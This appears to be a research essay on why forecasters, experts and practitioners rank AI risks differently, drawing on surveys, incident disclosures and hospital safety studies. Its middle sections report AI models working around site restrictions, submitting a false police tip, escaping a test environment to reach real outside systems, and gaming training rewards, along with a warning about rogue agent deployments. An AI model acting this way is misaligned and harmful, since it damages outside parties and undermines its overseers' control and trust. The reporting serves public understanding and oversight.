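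If everybody became certain that AGI was coming, superforecasters' estimates of the risk would, by their own account, more than quadruple. Their estimates would still be far lower than the experts', and the gap would grow from about two percentage points to five. The experts' better record on the pace of AI supports that part of their case, but it does little to support their views on what very capable AI would do and whether people could stop it.

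### Why accuracy on short questions tells little about rare catastrophes

The institute found no significant relationship between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of forecasters did not clearly favour either side. Siding with the better forecasters therefore cannot settle the argument, and because of how the Brier score is calculated, this will probably remain true for a long time.

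If AI causes no catastrophe by 2030, the experts' estimate of 0.35 per cent would score about 0.00001, and the superforecasters' 0.01 per cent would score even closer to zero. Both scores are nearly perfect, though one probability is 35 times the other. If 0.35 per cent were exactly right, we would expect one catastrophe in about 286 such periods, but we can observe only one. Even if there were still no catastrophe by 2100, the scores for estimates of 12 per cent and 2.13 per cent would differ by about 0.014, roughly the same as the difference between forecasting an 80 and an 84 per cent chance of rain on a day when it rains.

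Extinction is worse still. A high estimate could never earn its author a good score, because nobody would be left to calculate it.

The habits that help on short-term questions may also be wrong for unprecedented ones. Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that assumed current trends would continue. The institute says the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or things that change slowly. A rule that assumes no change can never predict a new kind of disaster, so its better record in the tournament is no reason to rely on it for questions about extinction.

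### What the concerned and the sceptical said would change their minds

Field suggested that sceptics may not know the AI safety literature. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested a similar idea in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned group.

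For eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the response of governments and the public to AI, which had grown after the release of GPT-4.

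Unfamiliarity with the subject can't explain much of the disagreement between these 22 people. It could still matter among other people, because the researchers chose sceptics who had kept their estimates below 1 per cent through months of the earlier tournament. A machine learning researcher who had never thought about the subject might be easier to persuade.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates, and focused on those that would be settled by 2030. The table gives median answers to four of them. "Risk" is the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers calculated the "if not" figures from the other answers. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

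| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 23% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 17% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 20% | 6% / 32% |
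| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 10% | 20% / 24% |

The question about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown was among the most useful for reducing disagreement between the groups. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would make them ten times as worried, while the concerned group would become slightly less worried if years passed without one. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

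This is partly because sceptics thought such a demonstration very unlikely. Anyone with a low estimate is also limited in how much they can expect it to change. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently see more than a 10 per cent chance of later putting it above 1 per cent, since a 10 per cent chance of believing 1 per cent already averages out at 0.1 per cent. A large shift is possible, but the sceptic has to think it unlikely beforehand. The researchers did not ask what would happen if several of these events occurred together, so the whole decade's evidence could close more of the gap than the answer to any single question.

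Impressive AI abilities were poor cruxes, as were faster economic growth and government testing rules. Neither group expected to learn much about the risk of catastrophe from AI solving novel mathematical problems, so AI's successes in mathematics since then should, on these answers, have changed few minds.

Each group would learn more from a change of mind among its own peers. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because the people each group trusts would change their minds only in response to surprising new evidence. This is reasonable, but it makes agreement within a group less convincing. If 50 specialists are all partly influenced by the same five, their shared estimate is much weaker evidence than 50 separate judgements.

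### Agreement over a longer period

Both the sceptics and the concerned group thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by then was 90 per cent, and the concerned group's was 88 per cent. But they disagreed widely about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

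The concerned group put the chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at a similar 30 per cent. In the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), Rosenberg and colleagues also stress that the groups differed less over longer periods.

The thousand-year question also covered more outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, so the longer period may not explain all of the change in the forecasts, though it probably explains most of it. When the researchers kept the date at 2100 but asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity, the medians were still 32 per cent and 1 per cent. Much of this disagreement is therefore about whether the danger is decades or centuries away, which matters a great deal to a government deciding what to do this year.

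However, the gap between the forecasts may matter less than it appears to. Several sceptics objected to being thought unworried, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1 per cent or 25 per cent.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute now collects forecasts much more often. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public responded. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

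In the eighth wave, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked all three groups about AI's overall impact on society and when AGI would arrive. For the first time, it also repeated a question from the first wave, in the summer of 2025. Repeated questions can show whether events bring experts and superforecasters closer to agreement, which months of debate in 2022 and 2023 hardly did. But two groups could agree that AI will have a large effect on society and still disagree as much as ever about the risk of catastrophe.

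Summaries of such forecasts need care. In February 2026, the institute reported on when superforecasters expected AI to beat them at forecasting. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that "bullish" was the wrong word for their answers and that the full report was more nuanced. The company has an interest in the answer, but readers can check its complaint against the full report.

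The panel could eventually provide the comparison between practitioners and specialists that the tournaments lack. Many of its industry members are probably practitioners, and some of the policy researchers are specialists. As questions resolve, the institute could score the two groups on the same questions. With 57 people in one group and 97 in the other, it would probably detect a gap of half a standard deviation, but a gap as small as the tournament's 0.18 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

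## AI safety: what developers and evaluators know from unpublished incidents

Most forecasters and survey respondents work from public information. Staff at AI companies, and the few outsiders given access, can also see test logs, internal incident reports and figures on how quickly models are improving. If those records contain alarming facts, people with and without access could rank the same risks differently even if both groups reason well. Several disclosures in 2026 make it possible to check who knew what at the time.

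### Secret incidents and unnoticed ones

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which the company's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form or working around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal, but Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

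In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website on 18 July, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). It was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages at the time. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the submission (Mitchell, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026) and told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). The police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam.

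For most of those 81 days, nobody at Anthropic or in the police knew about the tip, so it was not a secret. The same is true of a more serious event from January. The table lists what happened at Anthropic and when people learned of it.

| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic knew | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to a real outside system during a security test | January | August | 9 September |
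| Flawed training exercises taught models to cheat | By February | February to April | 31 August |
| Claude models gained access to real systems in three other incidents | Before late July | July | 30 July |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip | 18 July | More than two months later | 9 October |
| Models began improving about twice as fast | From late 2025 | At least partly by August | 5 November |

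Only the training problems and the faster progress fit the usual picture of insiders knowing something worrying that outsiders do not. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February staff discarded three days of training on a model that had begun to game its rewards. In April they froze changes to their training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the exercises for faults. Anthropic suspects that such faults contributed to the incidents that came to light in the summer. Employees who worked on training that spring therefore had a useful clue about how models might misbehave, months before outsiders could read about it.

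Anthropic found the security incidents only after a similar disclosure from OpenAI prompted it to look. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and turned up three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that this search missed some transcripts, which staff came across in August while preparing material for an outside evaluator. Those transcripts contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

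That result is fairly reassuring, because if the larger search had missed half of all such incidents, it would have found all four known ones only about one time in 16. But its designers already knew what those four looked like, so it may be worse at finding unfamiliar kinds of incidents.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic in July attributed the incidents to infrastructure and operational errors rather than to the models' alignment, saying the models had reasonably mistaken real systems for simulated ones. By 31 August it also blamed two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A security engineer who read only the July account could reasonably have blamed the incidents on misconfigured software.

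### What a practitioner could have known that summer

On 1 July 2026, an outside practitioner ranking AI risks could not have read about any of the incidents in the table, but general warnings were available. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, gained access to internal models and unpublished information at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a study summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June. METR concluded that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run without people's knowledge.

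Cases became public five weeks later. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July, as described in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

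OWASP published its list in early August, so its voters had probably decided before most of this was public. O'Reilly's respondents answered in September, after these three disclosures but before the one about Philadelphia. The summer's news gave them reason to worry about agents with excessive permissions, though they may have been worried already.

It is harder to say how far the incidents should have moved a practitioner's ranking, because the known rates differ by a factor of almost 10,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 runs, or 21 per cent. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. The institute had deliberately provided internet access, whereas many of the models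 in Anthropic's transcripts may never have had any. In both cases the models were attempting hacking exercises with their usual security safeguards switched off.

So even someone with all these records could not work out how often an ordinary company's agent would do the same. Anthropic argued in September that the misbehaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything. The October cases were much milder, but they qualify that claim a little because some arose in everyday internal work and the false tip came from a task unrelated to hacking. They are more relevant to a company that lets agents submit forms on the open web than to one that uses a chatbot to summarise documents.

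### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

Faster progress, though not an incident, affects how soon other hazards might arrive, and AI companies hold the best evidence about it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

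METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is an index of models' capabilities, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

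When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. On a simple reading, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

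Short summaries leave out much of this. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens with the statement that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. The opening doesn't mention well-specified tasks or the range.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence it had to leave out. Outside readers can therefore see those conclusions and some of the data, but they have to trust METR about the rest.

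METR has criticised Anthropic in public, which gives some grounds for that trust. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risk of AI automating research and found the evidence inadequate, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including an internal staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

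The November review also compared what Anthropic had told the public in August with what it had written privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes both versions. The public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out its uncertainty, so a reader could easily have taken two as an upper limit.

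Outsiders had some information. On 8 July, Kwa (2026), writing for METR but giving a personal view, started from Anthropic's published figure that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, applied several standard economic models, and found that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed. Progress may also speed up less than output per researcher, since a researcher who codes twice as fast may wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

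People with full access are also uncertain. METR says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers remain very unsure how to combine it. A 1.3-fold speedup would fit about 16 months of progress at the old rate into a year, while a threefold speedup would fit in three years' worth. People who have read the same confidential files can evidently still disagree about a great deal, so publishing the files would narrow the gap between insiders and outsiders but not close it.

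### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, all at companies building frontier models. Willison (2026) later gave the number as 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

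The letter makes it hard to argue that only outsiders take the danger seriously. It is much weaker evidence of how common that view is, because people chose whether to sign. If 20,000 employees could have signed, for example, the 1,324 who did would be under 7 per cent. The rest might have disagreed, never seen the letter or disliked signing letters.

The request was also modest. Someone who puts the chance of needing a slowdown at one in 50 could sign for the same reason that people insure their houses. The signatures therefore don't show how likely the signatories thought a catastrophe was, and can't be compared with the 5 per cent that machine learning researchers gave in 2023.

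The signatures also reveal little about unpublished evidence, because employees of one company differ widely in what they can see, and a signature does not show whether the signatory reads incident logs or works in sales. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure, so many signatories may have been reacting to public news. Anthropic was searching its transcripts that month and published the results two days after the letter, so a few signatories from Anthropic may have known more.

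Most signatories probably did not have to defy their employers. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI statement accepting that the world may at some point need to pace AI development. Anthropic later called for a verifiable mechanism for doing so as soon as possible. Support from company leaders makes signing easier and may have led some people to sign who otherwise would not have. Companies that are already ahead could also benefit from rules that slow their competitors, although most employees would benefit only indirectly.

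An anonymous survey of one company's whole staff would be more informative. It could ask each person for probabilities and for a list of the internal records they had read. If engineers who had read the incident logs were much more worried than engineers in similar jobs who had not, that would suggest access matters, unless they had sought out the logs because they were already worried.

### What public incident databases contain

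People without inside access have to rely on public collections of incidents. The AI Incident Database dates from 2020 and accepts submissions from anyone. Most submissions are links to news reports, and editors group the reports that concern the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software searches news from around the world and sorts events into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could have caused harm.

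Both collections depend largely on journalists hearing about an event. Neither could have included the July false tip before October, and the January break-in stayed out of the news for about eight months. Counts for recent months are therefore likely to rise as more events become public. Someone who compared this summer's incidents with last summer's as early as August would have underestimated the increase, or seen a fall where there was none.

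The databases also make companies that disclose incidents look dangerous. Anthropic published at least five accounts of its models' misbehaviour between 30 July and 23 October. A developer with as many incidents would have a cleaner public record if it had searched none of its transcripts or published nothing. A ranking of developers by known incidents would partly reflect how hard they looked for incidents and how honestly they reported them.

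Databases of AI harms also leave out harm that nobody connects with AI, as medical device reports do. OWASP took some of its incident data from one such database, so its counts probably have several of the same gaps.

### Reporting duties in the EU and California

Governments now receive some information that the public does not. Two laws require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents.

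| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Developers of frontier models |
| Since when | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 |
| What they must report | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Deaths or injuries from stolen models or loss of control, catastrophic harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls |
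| Deadline | Without undue delay; a voluntary code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Who receives the reports | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services |

Neither law gives the public a right to read individual reports. EU officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. California exempts the reports from its public records law, though the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. From January 2027, the office must produce an anonymized yearly summary. Large developers must also regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, so state officials may learn about hazards before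 any product reaches the market.

The AI Act has a separate duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It covers products on the EU market, so it would not reveal a developer's internal tests. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems.

Outsiders would have learned little about the incidents of 2026 under either law. The false tip injured nobody and falls far below both thresholds. The Claude break-ins also seem to fall outside California's definition, since Anthropic reported no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage. OpenAI's case is harder to classify. Its agents escaped the company's controls, but California's rule on such escapes requires deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU's code of practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches, so some of the break-ins might have qualified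 there. Deadlines also don't help while an incident goes unnoticed, and a 15-day limit that starts when a company discovers an incident would have started more than two months after the false tip.

### Reasons to keep incidents confidential, and to publish them

Security is the most defensible reason for keeping incidents secret. Anthropic did not name the affected organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A detailed account could help a criminal repeat what Claude had done by accident. But this reason usually no longer applies once the organisation has fixed the weakness, and even before then a company can usually publish the type of incident, the date and the harm.

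Competition is a more awkward reason for secrecy. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If rapid AI progress is dangerous, publishing the methods behind it could increase the danger, so this secrecy would serve the public as well as the company. But a company could give the same explanation for withholding any trade secret or embarrassing fact, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. It therefore matters that METR could read the evidence and describe what was missing.

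Confidentiality can also make people more candid. An engineer who left a test environment connected to the internet is more likely to admit it if the admission will not appear in a newspaper, much as clinicians report more freely when they do not expect blame. Making reports public could therefore leave everyone knowing less if it discouraged people from reporting.

The events of July are the best argument for disclosure because they show that publishing incidents can correct insiders' risk rankings as well as outsiders'. Anthropic discovered its own incidents only after OpenAI had announced one. If OpenAI had not done so, Anthropic's managers might have kept ranking such incidents low simply because they had never seen one.

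The people affected by an incident also have a claim to be told about it. Philadelphia's police could not protect themselves against false tips from an AI system without knowing they had received one. A spam filter blocked this one, but if it had got through, a detective might have spent days on it or questioned an innocent person.

Aviation offers a compromise. NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and other aviation workers in the United States, removes identifying details, and publishes the rest in a public, searchable database. A similar scheme could work well for the thousands of companies that use AI. It would give developers of frontier models much less anonymity, because there are so few of them that a description of the test would often identify the company.

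## What causes the gaps: salience, incentives, exposure and access to records compared

A company whose engineers and outside advisers rank AI risks differently needs to know why before it can do much about the gap. Sharing incident reports would help if the two groups had seen different evidence, but not if they had answered different questions. Some gaps don't need to be explained by differences between engineers and advisers, because two panels drawn from the same group would have disagreed too.

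### How far two similar panels disagree

In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) checked the work of two teams at teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust. In 2009 both teams had used failure mode and effects analysis to look for possible failures in how staff gave patients the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. In this method, a team maps a process, lists the ways each step could fail, and scores every failure for severity, probability and how hard it is to detect. The team then multiplies the three scores, each usually from 1 to 10, to get a priority number.

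Each team listed 50 failures, and only 17 appeared on both lists. The researchers reported a 17 per cent overlap, but they divided by all 100 entries, which counts each shared failure twice. The teams shared 20 per cent of the 83 different failures, and about a third of each team's list matched the other's. The overlap is small on any of these measures. The teams' scores also differed markedly, which gave them different priorities.

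If each team had drawn its 50 failures at random from one pool, an overlap of 17 would suggest a pool of about 147, including 64 that neither team had thought of. The real number is probably higher, because obvious failures tend to appear on both lists. Neither team listed omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which made up seven of the 22 relevant incidents in the trust's database over three years.

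Multiplying scores can make small disagreements look large. A failure that scores 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detectability has a priority number of 192, the same as one that scores 8, 3 and 8. If a team adds one point to the severity of each, the numbers become 256 and 216. Few people could confidently choose between a 3 and a 4, yet that one point can move a failure past several others in the ranking.

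Random disagreement matters most for small panels. The two hospital teams had 14 members in total, about seven each, and roughly seven safety researchers rated the statements in Field's survey. Averages from 200 people vary by chance only about a fifth as much as averages from seven. The hospital teams also had to think of the failures themselves, whereas most AI surveys give everyone the same list. The two hospitals may also have had different weaknesses, so some of the disagreement may have been justified.

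Chance therefore doesn't explain the widest gaps in AI well, such as the one between prompt injection's rank in OWASP's vote and its rank by incidents, though it is a good explanation for many differences of one or two places. A gap can also be statistically reliable but too small to matter. *Patient Safety Climate* (Nelson, Stone and colleagues, 2011) compared how two groups of specialists at 149 California hospitals rated their senior managers' engagement with safety. Infection prevention staff gave an average of 21.4 and quality directors 20.4, a statistically reliable difference that would hardly change what a hospital does.

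### Salience

If salience causes the gaps, people should overrate hazards that are vivid or often in the news, and groups that hear about different events should make different mistakes. The classic evidence comes from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). In one experiment, 74 people learned roughly how many Americans died each year from one cause, either car accidents or electrocution, and then estimated the figures for 40 other causes. On average they thought floods killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about nine times as many.

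The local newspaper's coverage had similar distortions. In the issues the researchers checked, it reported 9.6 times as many homicide deaths as suicide deaths, although suicide was more common.

Warning people about the problem did not help. The researchers asked new volunteers to improve on some badly wrong answers from an earlier experiment. They told one group how publicity and memorable cases distort such estimates, and gave examples. On average, 53.8 per cent of that group's answers were closer to the truth than the old ones, compared with 52.4 per cent in a group that wasn't warned. Simply asking security staff to ignore the headlines will therefore probably not make their survey answers much more accurate.

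More recent work casts doubt on the role of the news. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the 1978 data together with later studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media overreported dramatic deaths in all three countries, but only the American participants clearly overestimated them. The combined data were about seven times as likely if drama had no effect on people's estimates as if it had one. Deaths in people's own social circles predicted the estimates much better than media coverage did.

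Pachur's result makes salience harder to separate from exposure. A security engineer hears colleagues talk about leaked files, while a safety researcher hears about models that deceive their testers, so the two could form different impressions even if they read the same newspaper. But Pachur studied estimates of how often people die, whereas most AI surveys ask what worries people. News coverage may still affect worry, and it may also matter more for hazards like hijacked AI agents, since few people know anyone harmed by one.

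Surveying the same engineers about AI agents in June, August and December 2026 would have been a good way to test whether the July disclosures affected their concern through salience or learning. An effect of salience should have jumped in August and faded as news coverage declined, whereas concern based on something they learned from the incidents should have lasted.

### Employers and incentives

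Researchers can isolate an employer's influence by comparing people who have the same training but work for different kinds of organisation. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and 262 members of the public in Portland, Oregon, for *Intuitive Toxicology*, first published in 1992. Toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than toxicologists in universities and government did.

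In general, industry toxicologists were slightly more confident than other toxicologists that animal tests predict effects on people, but they tended to be less confident when a test suggested that a chemical causes cancer. Knowing more about animal tests could explain why they trusted the tests more or less overall, but it hardly explains why their trust depended on the result. The public's trust also depended on the result, but it rose sharply when a test pointed to cancer. Both groups seem to have trusted evidence more when it fit their view of chemicals.

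In *Intuitive toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1995) repeated the survey in Canada and again found that toxicologists' technical judgements correlated with their type of employer, as well as their sex and worldview.

The pattern also appears in views of nuclear energy and waste. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers. Those at universities or in state and local government tended to see greater risks than those in federal organisations, private laboratories or business consultancies, whatever their field of research. Profit can't fully explain this, because federal employees had none to make, though the federal government was responsible for disposing of the waste. Life scientists also saw greater risks than physicists, chemists and engineers did.

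Each of these surveys covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether employers change people's views or people choose employers who share their views. Someone who thinks chemicals are mostly harmless, for example, has one less reason to refuse a job at a chemical company. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by surveying the same people before and after they change jobs.

Machine learning researchers do not fit the pattern. If AI companies influenced their staff as chemical companies may have done, industry researchers should give lower estimates of extinction risk than academics, but the two groups' medians were the same in the survey by Grace and colleagues. The survey could have missed a modest difference because industry researchers were less likely to respond, and it provides no evidence about the incentives of safety specialists.

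### Exposure

If exposure matters, people who do the work should see its hazards differently from people who manage it, even within one organisation. Hospitals are a good place to check this. Singer, Falwell and colleagues (2008), in *Patient Safety Climate in US hospitals*, surveyed 18,361 staff at 92 hospitals about "safety climate", which includes whether managers support safety and whether staff fear blame for mistakes. Among frontline staff, 17.6 per cent of answers indicated a problem, compared with 12.4 per cent among senior managers.

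Incentives could also explain this gap, because senior managers are responsible for safety and have a reason to think well of it. Comparing nurses with physicians helps to separate the two causes. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) helped to fund the study, and AHRQ's *Perception of patient safety climate in hospitals varies by management level* gives the results by profession:

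| | Frontline staff | Senior managers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 19.1% | 11.5% | 7.6 points |
| Physicians | 17.0% | 16.1% | 0.9 points |

The researchers suggest that this is because most physicians who become managers continue to treat patients, whereas most other managers stop working at the bedside when promoted. If responsibility for the hospital's record were enough to make managers optimistic, the physicians among them should have been optimistic too. This is better evidence for exposure as a cause than a simple comparison of managers with staff, but it isn't proof, because nurses and physicians differ in other ways, such as how much they fear blame. The survey also measured opinions of the hospital, so it can't show whether managers would rank particular hazards differently.

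*Patient safety climate in general public hospitals in China* reports a similar gap, with problems in 7.45 per cent of managers' answers and 10.19 per cent of physicians'.

The people closest to the work also seem to have been better informed. *Relationship of safety climate and safety performance in hospitals* compared staff opinions of the safety climate with indicators of possible harm to patients at 91 US hospitals. The indicators showed a lower risk where frontline staff thought the climate was better, but senior managers' opinions did not predict the risk. A hospital has far fewer senior managers than frontline staff, though, so chance may have affected the managers' average more.

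### Why exposure can raise or lower concern

Hospital staff who worked at the bedside were more critical, but helicopter pilots worried less with experience. In the study by Thomson and colleagues, experienced pilots rated five of 13 incident types as significantly less risky than trainees did. Three of the five (birdstrikes, lightning strikes and electrical failures) did not appear in the incident figures, so experience may have corrected some needless fear.

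Experience may also have made the pilots bolder. The researchers described five situations, such as a rescue in which taking four more casualties would overload the helicopter, and asked each person what they would do. People with more flying hours chose the risky option more often (a correlation of 0.42). The experienced pilots were also older, so the hours may not be the cause. If they are, they made pilots better at judging which incidents are common but also more willing to take risks.

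Whether exposure raises or lowers concern may depend on how people interpret near misses. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that managers often count near misses as successes and so feel safer. In a later study by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen went on to underestimate the danger and take more risks (abstract quoted in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). *Interpreting near misses*, from AIHA, an association for workplace health and safety professionals, explains that these researchers call a near miss "resilient" when people believe good work prevented the accident and "vulnerable" when they believe luck did.

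The same event can reassure one person and alarm another. If a permission setting stops an AI agent from deleting a customer database, one engineer may conclude that the controls work and worry less about agents. Another may remember that somebody switched the setting on only the day before, and worry more. If a hundred engineers split evenly between these reactions, their average concern might not change, and researchers surveying them could wrongly conclude that exposure had no effect.

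A run of harmless near misses is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each one had a 10 per cent chance of becoming a disaster, a team would still have a 12 per cent chance of getting through 20 of them unharmed. Routine success may also have made O'Reilly's respondents relaxed about AI-written phishing. They may be right if their filters are good, but they can't tell how good the filters are from the absence of harm alone.

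### Access to records

If the gaps come from access to records, they should shrink when both groups see the same records. The nearest test is *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024), a study of a German radiotherapy department where a single group of experts had already listed and scored 23 possible failures. Staff then submitted 304 reports over 15 months. The reports added 16 failures to the list, and these scored about as high for priority as the original 23. But the reports changed only one of the 23 original estimates of how often a failure occurs.

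The records therefore did more to lengthen the list than to reorder it. This was partly by design. The researchers knew staff might not report everything, so they never lowered an estimate for lack of reports. Twelve of the original failures kept their scores even though staff had reported no incidents matching them.

It is also unclear how much of the longer list was due to the records. The department had no comparison group, and in the English hospitals a second team, without using incident reports, listed 33 failures that the first had missed. A fair test would be to give one team the reports, ask a similar team to think again without them, and compare what each added or moved.

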